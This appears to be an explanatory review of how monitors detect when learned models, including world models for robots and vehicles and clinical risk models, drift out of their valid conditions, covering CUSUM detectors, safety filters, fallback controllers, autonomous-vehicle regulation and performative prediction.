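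In a test much like the delivery fleet's problem, Domberg and Schildbach also put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped and sometimes spun in corners, yet the average observation error hardly changed. The error in the predicted turning rate rose sharply, but averaging over all the variables hid the increase. If 20 variables usually have equal errors and one error grows to five times its usual size, the average rises by only 20%. Engineers could monitor each variable separately, raising the alarm thresholds to limit the extra false alarms that come with more tests. The error in the predicted reward is a poor substitute because the reward falls only after the car has started to slide.

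### Changepoint-Aware World Models

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies CUSUM to DreamerV3's dynamics loss, which measures how far the predicted latent state is from the one inferred after the next observation. The detector takes a reading every 100 frames, standardises it using the mean and standard deviation of 100 recent readings, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to the CUSUM total. When the total crosses the alarm threshold of 8, the system discards all but the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored experiences, so that the model soon trains only on data from the changed world.

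Yang tested this on the simulated walking figure by doubling gravity or halving the strength of its actuators. The table shows the average return in the first 30,000 frames after the change, over three runs.

| Change | Keep training on all data | Restart the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Actuator strength halved | 172 | 183 | 278 |

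Yang's headline gains of 153 and 95 are the differences, before rounding, between discarding old data and restarting the model. Compared with continuing to train, the gains in this period are about 55 and 106. Yang triggered the responses at the known frame of the change, so every figure in the table assumes a perfectly timed alarm. The table therefore shows the value of the response, not the quality of the detector.

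Doubled gravity is the only change for which Yang reports a run with the detector in control. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames late, with no false alarm before the change. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the system's return was 203 higher than with continued training, which matches the result with perfect timing. The delay did little harm because the walking figure had tens of thousands of frames to recover, but a vehicle approaching an obstacle would have much less time. The evidence covers only one task, and all the runs started from the same trained agent.

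The detector is designed to ignore slow drift. An agent that is still learning has a changing loss even in a stable world, and with a fixed baseline, the detector would flag this as a change in the environment. The moving baseline prevents this by following the loss. Suppose the loss rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every 10,000 frames. The baseline is on average about 55 readings old, so each new reading is only about 0.055 standard deviations above it, much less than the 0.5 that the detector subtracts. After a million frames, the loss has risen by ten standard deviations, but the newest reading is still close to the baseline.

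The slow polishing of a road is this kind of change. If the vehicle's model keeps training, it may adapt to the loss of grip and continue to predict well, so a monitor of prediction error would have even less to detect. But the braking proof would still assume a deceleration of 5 m/s². A baseline fixed when the engineers last checked the road would preserve evidence of the change, provided that the monitored model is also kept fixed.

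### Checking a plan before carrying it out

An alarm based on observed errors can't prevent the first bad action. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) instead check each predicted state while the planner is still searching. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on the same states as the world model. Its rebuilding error is higher for states unlike those in the training data. The planner penalizes plans whose predicted states have high error, so it favors plans that stay close to the training data.

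Jing and Boularias tested the method on simulated robots that push small particles, push a rope or move a cloth, with deliberately limited training data. The average distance between the final arrangement and the goal fell by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. Each average covers only five scenes, and the results depend on how heavily the planner weights novelty. The weight that worked best for rope made the particle results worse than having no check. They acknowledge that the method is biased against states it hasn't seen, including harmless ones.

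A predicted state can also look familiar because the prediction is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car heads into a dangerous area missing from the world model's training data, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly appear in a safe, familiar place. A check on the predicted state alone would accept this prediction, so the paper's system, UNISafe, checks the transition from one state to the next.

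UNISafe works in four steps:

1. Several networks predict the next latent state, and a formula separates their disagreement from the randomness that they all expect.
2. The researchers set a threshold using separate recordings from familiar conditions, so that most familiar transitions fall below it.
3. The system treats any transition above the threshold as a failure, along with known failures such as a falling block. It then estimates from which states some sequence of actions could still avoid every failure.
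4. Before each action, a filter predicts the next state and substitutes a safer action if the robot would get too close to a state with no way out.

In a driving test whose training data contained no failures, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of unsafe states, while a version that looked for unusual states without considering the action identified 56%. In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe was also more cautious, replacing 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the simpler filter, and leaving 8% of the attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought down the tower, and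 UNISafe again prevented more failures than the simpler filter.

The threshold limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbance occurs while the robot is operating, and polishing is such a disturbance. The filter would approve a familiar braking manoeuvre on the polished road because all its networks learned from roads with better grip.

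### Can a score pick out the plans that will fail?

Several results from 2026 suggest that novelty and prediction error poorly predict whether a particular plan will work. Researchers evaluate such measures by their AUROC, the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen plan that fails as more suspicious than a randomly chosen plan that works. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

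Tian and colleagues tried to tell apart plans that still worked and plans that longer searches had made fail. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task where an arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both tasks. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked good, so the predictions contained little evidence against them.

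A score too weak to judge a finished plan can still improve the search, because it only has to favor the better plan slightly more often over thousands of comparisons. Tian and colleagues use a second small network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the total movement commanded between them. If the plan's actual commands don't add up to that estimate, the planner penalizes the plan. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, compared with 61% using disagreement among predictors. It did not significantly help most planners that rarely lost good plans, and in one of those cases success fell from 67% to 52%.

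Maes and colleagues examined prediction errors after plans had run, using a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They ran 256 plans at each of four levels of shift, from the original training recordings to random movements with changed colours, shapes and sizes. Prediction errors rose as conditions became less familiar, but the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped at every level. They found this pattern with two world models.

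Maes and colleagues found that the size of a model's error mostly did not show which plans would fail. This is consistent with the gravity and gear experiments, where the monitor only had to detect that something had changed. An average over a whole run can hide a small but harmful error at the moment the agent touches the block, while a large error in the background may do no harm. Visual changes alone were enough to cause failures. Changing the background colour reduced one model's success rate from 51% to 6%.

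### Looking for a specific change

A monitor can do better if engineers know what kind of change to look for. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in how a robot carries out its commands, such as an arm that moves in a slightly wrong direction or with too little force. ACTUS keeps the world model frozen and calculates how the model's prediction would change if the commands were slightly rotated or weakened. It then tests whether the observed error points in the direction of one of those changes.

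The direction of the prediction error helps because a latent state contains many numbers. Suppose the error has 200 independent components, each with a variance of 1. The sum of their squares averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A fault that shifts one component by three standard deviations adds only 9 to that average, so it is easier to detect in that component than in the sum. The total error can even fall when an actuator weakens, because the robot moves less and smaller movements are easier to predict.

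Li and colleagues tested 254 artificial shifts in three simulated tasks. For the weakest shifts, the total squared error had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. ACTUS beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was nearly perfect. Its measured AUROC was within 0.05 of the value their theory predicted. Engineers could therefore estimate from normal data which faults the monitor is likely to miss.

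After an alarm, the system corrects its commands for the estimated shift. This raised the success rate at pushing the block from 65% to 86%, close to the 87% achieved without a fault. On the harder cube task, the rate rose from 38% to 43%, compared with 52% without a fault. These results pooled data from 50 episodes with the same fault. A single robot running one episode after another took up to sixteen episodes to achieve 86% of the gain of a planner that knew the true shift.

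The researchers turned the base joint of a real robot arm by 10 degrees without the joint sensors registering it. ACTUS estimated the rotation at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera, and correcting for it reduced the typical reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3–5.5 mm. However, Li and colleagues show that if a shift is smaller than the model's usual variation between sessions, no number of episodes in one session will reveal it. Normal recordings from the same session can remove this limit.

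ACTUS would suit a delivery vehicle with worn brakes, because they weaken every stop. A polished road is a harder case, because the vehicle still responds normally to gentle commands, so ACTUS would have nothing to estimate.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

In most of these experiments, researchers made one abrupt change to a fully trained system. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. Li and colleagues included faults that drift or fade, but only within episodes of twelve short blocks of actions, so we can learn little from them about wear over months. Several faults at once, or a fault in unfamiliar weather, would also make it harder to tell what had changed.

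The scoring also penalizes late alarms only lightly. A simulated figure that falls can get up or start again, so a late alarm loses it some reward, whereas the fleet's first late alarm could lead to a collision. The tests are too short to establish a useful false-alarm rate. The model car ran for less than an hour, while 100 delivery vehicles accumulate 800 hours of driving in an eight-hour day.

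The experimenters also decided when gravity, grip or actuator strength would change, and the robot's actions could not make the change happen sooner. But the delivery fleet wears down its own road, so how fast the road changes depends on how much the vehicles drive and how hard they brake.

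## What should a system do when its model is in doubt?

An alarm can prevent a collision only if the vehicle still has room to respond safely. When a delivery vehicle turns onto the polished street at 10 m/s, CUSUM takes about 24 readings, or 24 m of driving, to detect the loss of grip. The vehicle then needs another 16.7 m to stop, so the alarm comes too late for any obstacle in the first 41 m of the street. Halving the sensor's noise cuts the total to about 24 m, but even with no detection delay the vehicle would need 16.7 m to stop, and only a lower speed shortens that distance.

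### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a complex controller without proving it correct. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a decision module switches to a much simpler one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, when necessary. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight software pairs a sophisticated controller with one based on the control laws of the older 747.

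The switch has to happen while the machine is in a recoverable state, one from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend assessing recovery relative to a specified backup controller, since one controller may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. At each check, the decision module computes which states the machine could reach by the next check and switches if any of them is not recoverable. With braking of 5 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs a gap of 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. It covers 1 m between checks, so the simple controller has to take over before the gap falls below 11 m.

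Like ModelPlex's controller monitor, the decision module relies on the braking model, so on a polished road it switches to the trusted controller too late. The trusted controller is also little help if engineers tested it under the assumption that has just failed.

Both the fallback and the decision module therefore have to assume weaker braking, such as 3 m/s², before anyone knows that the grip has gone. Every day, the fleet's vehicles must either start braking much earlier or drive more slowly, but they are safe down to 3 m/s² without an alarm. If the fleet wants the shorter gap on good roads, it depends on the monitor again.

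*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) proposes a similar design for a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft along a runway using camera images. A monitor can switch from the network's output to a fallback. Possible fallbacks range from dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, speed and heading, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

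One failure that has been studied is dirt or an insect on an aircraft's camera lens. A second neural network that used the same camera would be a poor fallback. Dead reckoning doesn't need the camera, but its errors grow with distance. If the heading estimate is 1° off, the aircraft will be about 17 m from the centre line after a kilometre, so this fallback is safe only for a short time.

A delay in the monitor leaves the fallback less room to recover. One of He and colleagues' example rules raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10° persists for more than ten seconds. Waiting filters out brief errors that the controller would correct anyway. But at 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10° off course moves almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds, and the fallback has to be able to recover from there.

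He and colleagues used a flight simulator to map which starting positions and headings led to successful runs. With a limit of 40 feet on the sideways error, around half the runs succeeded, and those starting left of the centre line tended to do much better than those starting on the right. Engineers could use the same method to map the states from which a fallback can recover, though the map would be only as accurate as the simulator.

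### Ten seconds for the driver

An automated vehicle's operational design domain lists the conditions in which it is permitted to operate, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. If the trip can't or shouldn't continue, the driver or the system brings the vehicle to what the standards body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, though a stop on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one in a traffic lane.

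Regulators approve vehicles for a particular domain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a map of its domain in Northern California, including an extension that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. Such a map defines which roads the cars may use, but it can't show where a construction crew will close a lane a year later.

UN Regulation 157 sets handover times for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person in the driver's seat remains available to take over. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand and must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, slowing to a stop and normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

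The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². The system must therefore keep driving safely for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after its alarm, compared with about 200 m at 60 km/h.

This works well for a limit the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, because the regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. It works less well if the system's model of the road has failed, because that same system has to keep driving for the next ten seconds. For severe failures, the regulation allows the minimum risk manoeuvre to start immediately.

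California also lets people outside the car raise an alarm. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can electronically request that a company direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A car at 105 km/h covers 3.5 km in that time, so the rule can keep vehicles away from a fire across town but is too slow to stop one already approaching a closed lane.

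### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo's taxis have no driver who can take over. They began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

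On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed them from late July. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite those changes.

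Waymo responded that safety was "at the foundation of everything we do" and that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. It continued tests with specialists behind the wheel and its service on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. To return to Californian freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

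It is unclear from the incidents alone whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and responded badly. Zou makes a similar distinction, arguing that a vehicle has to both detect a change in its conditions and work out what the change means for safety. If the three cars ran the same software, they could not count as independent checks on one another. The regulator was the slowest monitor, taking six days to act. Its response was in effect a fleet-wide fallback to a smaller operational design domain.

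Waymo analyzed 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. A separate study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles.

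This record can be accurate and still provide almost no evidence about freeway closures. In its analysis of data through March 2026, Waymo says it compares crash rates only on surface streets because its freeway mileage is still limited. The analysis also counts only crashes, so a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a system that no longer exists may have driven many of those miles. Waymo pools data across versions because splitting it would weaken the statistics. Pooling makes sense for estimating an average, but it could hide a new weakness in the latest version.

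### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and, if it misses nothing, one real alarm, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. This is still a good monitor. If it checks the model ten times a second, it raises a false alarm only once in 3.6 million checks, but real failures are 100 times rarer than that.

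At these rates, operators of the delivery fleet, which drives 800 hours a day, would get eight false alarms a day and a real one about every twelve days. A service that gives 500,000 twenty-minute rides a week would produce about 1,670 false alarms and 17 real ones each week.

People adjust to such odds. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave volunteers a task to do while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the volunteers responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. Most of the others responded to all of them or none. Operators who matched their responses to a 1% rate would ignore 99 alarms in 100, probably including the real one. The experiment didn't test rates nearly that low, and professional operators have more at stake than volunteers. Still, it would be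 unwise to design a system that relies on people to keep taking alarms seriously when almost all of them are false.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor's false alarms have to become 100 times rarer. CUSUM then needs only about nine more readings to detect the delivery vehicle's sudden loss of grip, but about 920 more, or over 900 m of driving, to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

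A follow-up test can also filter out false alarms. Suppose each alarm leads to a brake test that confirms every real loss of grip but only 1 false alarm in 100. Operators would then see about one false alarm for every real one. But the test has to be independent of the original reading, because a faulty accelerometer could produce the alarm and then confirm it.

The best threshold also depends on the response. With 100 false alarms for each real one, responding automatically to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in the real case is more than 100 times the harm caused by each unnecessary response. Slowing down for a minute on a quiet street easily meets that test. Stopping in a freeway lane may not, because each unnecessary stop could cause a crash. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and require stronger evidence before the vehicle stops, provided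 there is still time to gather it.

### Stop, slow down or relearn?

Stopping is the natural choice if the vehicle can reach a stopping place without relying on the failed model and can stand there safely. A delivery vehicle on an empty street usually meets both conditions. On a freeway, a stopped vehicle could be hit from behind. A driver at 30 m/s who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and so may be unable to avoid a stationary car just beyond a bend.

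Waymo's analysis includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. Through March 2026, its cars were involved in 73 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 139. That 48% reduction is the smallest for any crash type in the comparison, and the reduction for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%. Even a very careful car has limited control over the driver behind it. However, the front-to-rear figures don't show who hit whom or how many cars had stopped because of a fault, so we can't use them to judge how dangerous such stops are.

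Some machines can't just stop. Ma and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot carrying a load over ground whose friction is uncertain. The robot may have to adjust its footing before it can wait safely. Fleets have a further problem, because all the vehicles may stop for the same reason. If the first frost triggered the alarm in 100 delivery vehicles at once, they could block streets that ambulances need.

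A system can keep working by acting more cautiously, which suits changes that leave the model's structure intact. If only the road's grip has fallen, a car can restore its stopping distance by slowing down. But caution about the wrong thing doesn't help, and slowing down doesn't keep a car from entering a construction closure where people are working. Ma and colleagues warn that repeated waiting can also cause deadlock or make other road users behave less predictably. They list other options, including gathering more information, for example by creeping forward until the car can see past an obstruction. Creeping is safe only if the car can still stop for whatever comes into view.

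The system also needs a rule for when to stop being cautious. Gentle braking reveals little about grip, so a week without incidents doesn't show that the grip has returned. Without a test stop or an outside measurement, the fleet either stays slow indefinitely or speeds up without good reason.

Of the three responses, only relearning can make the model accurate again after a permanent change. But it needs data from the changed world, and the vehicle must stay safe while collecting it. Relearning is also unsafe if the model is in doubt because of a faulty sensor. If the accelerometer starts to read high, the updated model will overestimate how strongly the vehicle can brake, and the vehicle will follow too closely.

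Retraining a model can hide a change that someone should have reported, even when the retrained model is accurate. Suppose polishing reduces the available braking by 0.04 m/s² a week, hard stops reveal the loss, and engineers retrain the model every weekend. A monitor that raises an alarm when braking falls 0.5 m/s² short of the current model's prediction will never do so. After 50 weeks, the model correctly predicts 3 m/s², but the safety proof still assumes 5 m/s², and the vehicle still keeps only 10 m clear.

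A fixed baseline would preserve the evidence, but engineers also have to compare each update with the assumptions in the proof. As soon as the estimated braking falls below 5 m/s², the fleet has to slow down until someone proves a new limit, however well the updated model predicts. Ma and colleagues propose that systems retain failures and near misses together with the assumptions that failed. This would help because retraining would then leave a record of what had changed. Otherwise, each update removes some of the evidence that a monitor needs. Researchers have measured this conflict between retraining and monitoring in systems whose predictions alter their own outcomes.

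## What happens to detection when using a model changes the outcomes it predicts?

A bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example and calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting shift in the data performative drift. It is one form of self-caused change, which is change in the world caused by the system that uses the model.

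A model is harder to monitor when using it changes the outcomes it predicts. Acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have shown it to be wrong. Decisions based on the model also determine which data the monitor receives. When the data shift, it may be unclear whether the model or something outside it caused the shift.

### A model that fits the world it has made

Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

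One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on a feature x, which is 1 or −1, and on the model's score. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx, and the model predicts 0.5 + θx. When x is 1 and nobody has deployed a model, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so engineers start with a prediction of 70%. Deploying that prediction raises the true probability to 74%. They retrain the model to predict 74%, and the probability rises to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the prediction and the true probability both converge to 75%.

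The optimal model in this example predicts 83%, while the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. It has a lower average squared error than the stable model (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. With enough data, a monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would raise an alarm about the optimal model but not about the stable one, even though the stable model has also moved the chance of heads away from its original 70%. A stable model's average residual does not show how far the model has changed the world.

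Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal.

The direction of the feedback also matters, because it can hide a model's errors or make its correct predictions look wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction, even if the patient would have survived with treatment. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted and a follow-up visit prevents it, the prediction looks wrong, even though the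 patient would have been readmitted without the visit.

The delivery fleet does not quite fit Perdomo and colleagues' framework, which assumes that deploying the same model at different times produces the same data. Tyre wear accumulates, so the road has less grip in December than in June even if the driving program hasn't changed.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had met this problem decades earlier. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another. The classic case is the Phillips curve, which relates low unemployment to high inflation. If a government accepts higher inflation to reduce unemployment, people come to expect that inflation and the relation shifts. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas concluded that models built on such relations could not validly compare policies,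 however well they forecast in the short term.

Econometricians call a relation super exogenous if, among other conditions, its parameters stay the same when the process generating its inputs changes. To test for this, they look for a break in policy, such as a change in how the money supply grows, and check whether the relation for money demand changed at the same time. Many studies found no matching break, which seemed to suggest that Lucas's critique mattered little in practice.

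Lindé (2001) offers a different explanation in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*. In a simulated economy where the critique was quantitatively important, the test could not detect it in small samples. Other economists have added that such tests often assume the data are equally noisy before and after the policy change, so they can miss a real break if the noise differs.

Finding no break in twenty years of data can be weak evidence that an economic relation would survive a new policy. Suppose economists have ten years of quarterly data on each side of a policy change, and that both the input and the noise have a standard deviation of 1. If the slope of the relation falls from 1.0 to 0.7, a test at the 5% level detects the drop only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 44 years of data on each side.

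### When treatment removes the evidence

Hospitals face a more immediate version of the problem. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care, and doctors give antibiotics to those at high risk. If a treated patient stays well, that outcome alone doesn't show whether the treatment worked or the patient was never in danger. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study when data from untreated patients alone are enough to monitor such a model in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*.

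The overall illness rate among untreated patients can mislead a monitor about a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with a 10% risk and a 40% risk, and the model scores both groups correctly. If doctors treat nobody, 25% fall ill. If they come to trust the model and treat four-fifths of the high-risk group, only 15% of the untreated patients fall ill, because most of them are now low-risk. A monitor of the overall rate would detect a large change, although the model is as accurate as before. The rate among untreated patients is still 10% in the low-risk group and 40% in the high-risk group, so Feng and colleagues monitor outcomes among patients with the same score.

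Another approach is to give more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. But this requires knowing how likely doctors are to treat each patient, which changes as their trust in the model changes. This approach also gives a few unusual patients very large weights.

Monitoring by score works under either of two conditions, provided that the outcomes used for monitoring are not also used for retraining. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other information, such as age, monitoring can compare patients who match on both the score and that information, but only if the hospital records it.

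Under the other condition, time-constant selection bias, doctors may use information that nobody records. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 40% risk of falling ill, but doctors identify and treat some of those most at risk, so only 30% of the untreated patients fall ill. If the true risk rises to 50% and the rate among untreated patients rises to 40%, the bias is ten points both times, so the monitor still measures the correct increase. This works only if the bias stays the same. In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model deteriorated, and the monitor's power to detect the change fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely.

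### A CUSUM for a changing mix of patients

Their monitor, a score-based CUSUM, adds up prediction errors. ("Score" here means the slope of the log-likelihood, not the patient's risk score.) In its simplest form, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% adds 0.7 to the total if they fall ill and subtracts 0.3 if they stay well. The monitor computes this total from every possible change point up to the present and uses the largest in absolute value. Unlike Page's CUSUM, it doesn't require engineers to specify the size of the change in advance.

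The alarm threshold has to allow for the changing mix of patients. The computer simulates outcomes many times for the patients who actually arrived, as if nothing had changed, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the simulated histories would have caused an alarm. If the baseline is uncertain, the computer estimates it from earlier patients only. False alarms exceed the target when the initial set of reliable data is small.

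Feng and colleagues then simulated several ways in which doctors and engineers might interfere with detection.

In the over-trust simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risks shifted symmetrically, for low-risk and high-risk patients alike, over-trust made little difference to the detection delay and may even have shortened it. When the shift was concentrated in high-risk patients, over-trust lengthened the delay substantially because few of those patients went untreated. If detection requires 50 untreated high-risk patients, 100 high-risk patients are enough when doctors treat half of them, but 2,500 are needed when doctors treat 98%.

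Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large shift, the median alarm came 80 observations later than with a fixed model. After a smaller shift, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, because retraining often corrected the model first. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating.

They also applied the monitor to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. A model trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. They locked the model and monitored it from mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had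 affected many people's health, so the alarm did not identify the cause. The threshold also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

A second version retrained the model every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The monitor raised no alarm, but this is weak evidence that retraining had solved the problem. With only part of the data, the monitor took until October 2020 to collect its first 200 patients, so its baseline probably included patients from after the shift.

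### Choosing what to monitor

How we define a model's failure affects how quickly a monitor can detect it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can either schedule a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Each monitoring design combines one of three definitions of failure with data from either ordinary care or a randomised choice between the two options.

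| What the monitor checks | Assumptions with ordinary data | Assumptions with randomised data |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of positive and negative predictions | Doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, and every patient could receive either option | Every patient could receive either option |
| The same accuracy within chosen subgroups | Same as above | Same as above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Doctors' choices depend only on recorded information | None |

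With ordinary data, the two accuracy checks also need an initial period in which engineers learn how doctors respond to the model. The check for extreme predictions doesn't need this period, but its alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that it was always wrong about a small subgroup.

In simulations with a sudden change, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful method that accounted for treatment. A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone. This was partly because of a bias, since the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using it. In other simulations, the naive monitor was among the slowest.

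Randomisation gave more patients follow-up appointments, which sped up detection when the change affected those patients. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because there were fewer of them. Engineers should therefore randomise with a particular failure in mind. Randomisation made little difference to the check on extreme predictions, and according to the study, using ordinary data for that check is reasonable in this case. This still requires that recorded information explain doctors' choices, which the hospital cannot verify from the same data.

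### Did the model cause the change?

An ordinary drift detector can show that data have changed, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents CheckerBoard detection, which tests for the cause by temporarily replacing the model's predictions with an artificial pattern that alternates between labels.

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into two income bands. For the first 1,000 applications, it approves everyone in one band and refuses everyone in the other, then it switches which band it approves. If approval attracts similar applicants, a band's share of applicants should grow while the bank approves it and stop growing after the switch. There is no reason to expect an outside change, such as a recession, to follow the bank's timetable. The method measures how the density of each class changes within each period, then tests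 whether the changes differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

The researchers simulated this with 100,000 cases per run and 50 runs per setting. A parameter controlled how much each matching prediction changed the chance of seeing similar cases again. The table gives detection rates for two of their experiments.

| Strength of feedback | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions make similar cases more common, in one class only |
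|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

At the weakest setting, the method did no better than with no feedback. Its false-detection rate ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but they chose a statistical threshold meant to allow only 1%.

In tests that added artificial feedback to real datasets on water quality and loans, the method detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time. It failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It can also fail when outside changes happen more often than the pattern swaps. A gradual outside change that moves cases from one block of the pattern to another can look like feedback.

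ADWIN, a standard detector that watches inputs, was better at detecting feedback from a deployed model at every feedback strength except the lowest, though it could not identify the cause. DDM, which watches prediction errors, failed every time because the feedback did not raise the model's error rate and could lower it. CheckerBoard detection also worked less well alongside a model that was already changing the data. Once such a model reaches a stable state, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect.

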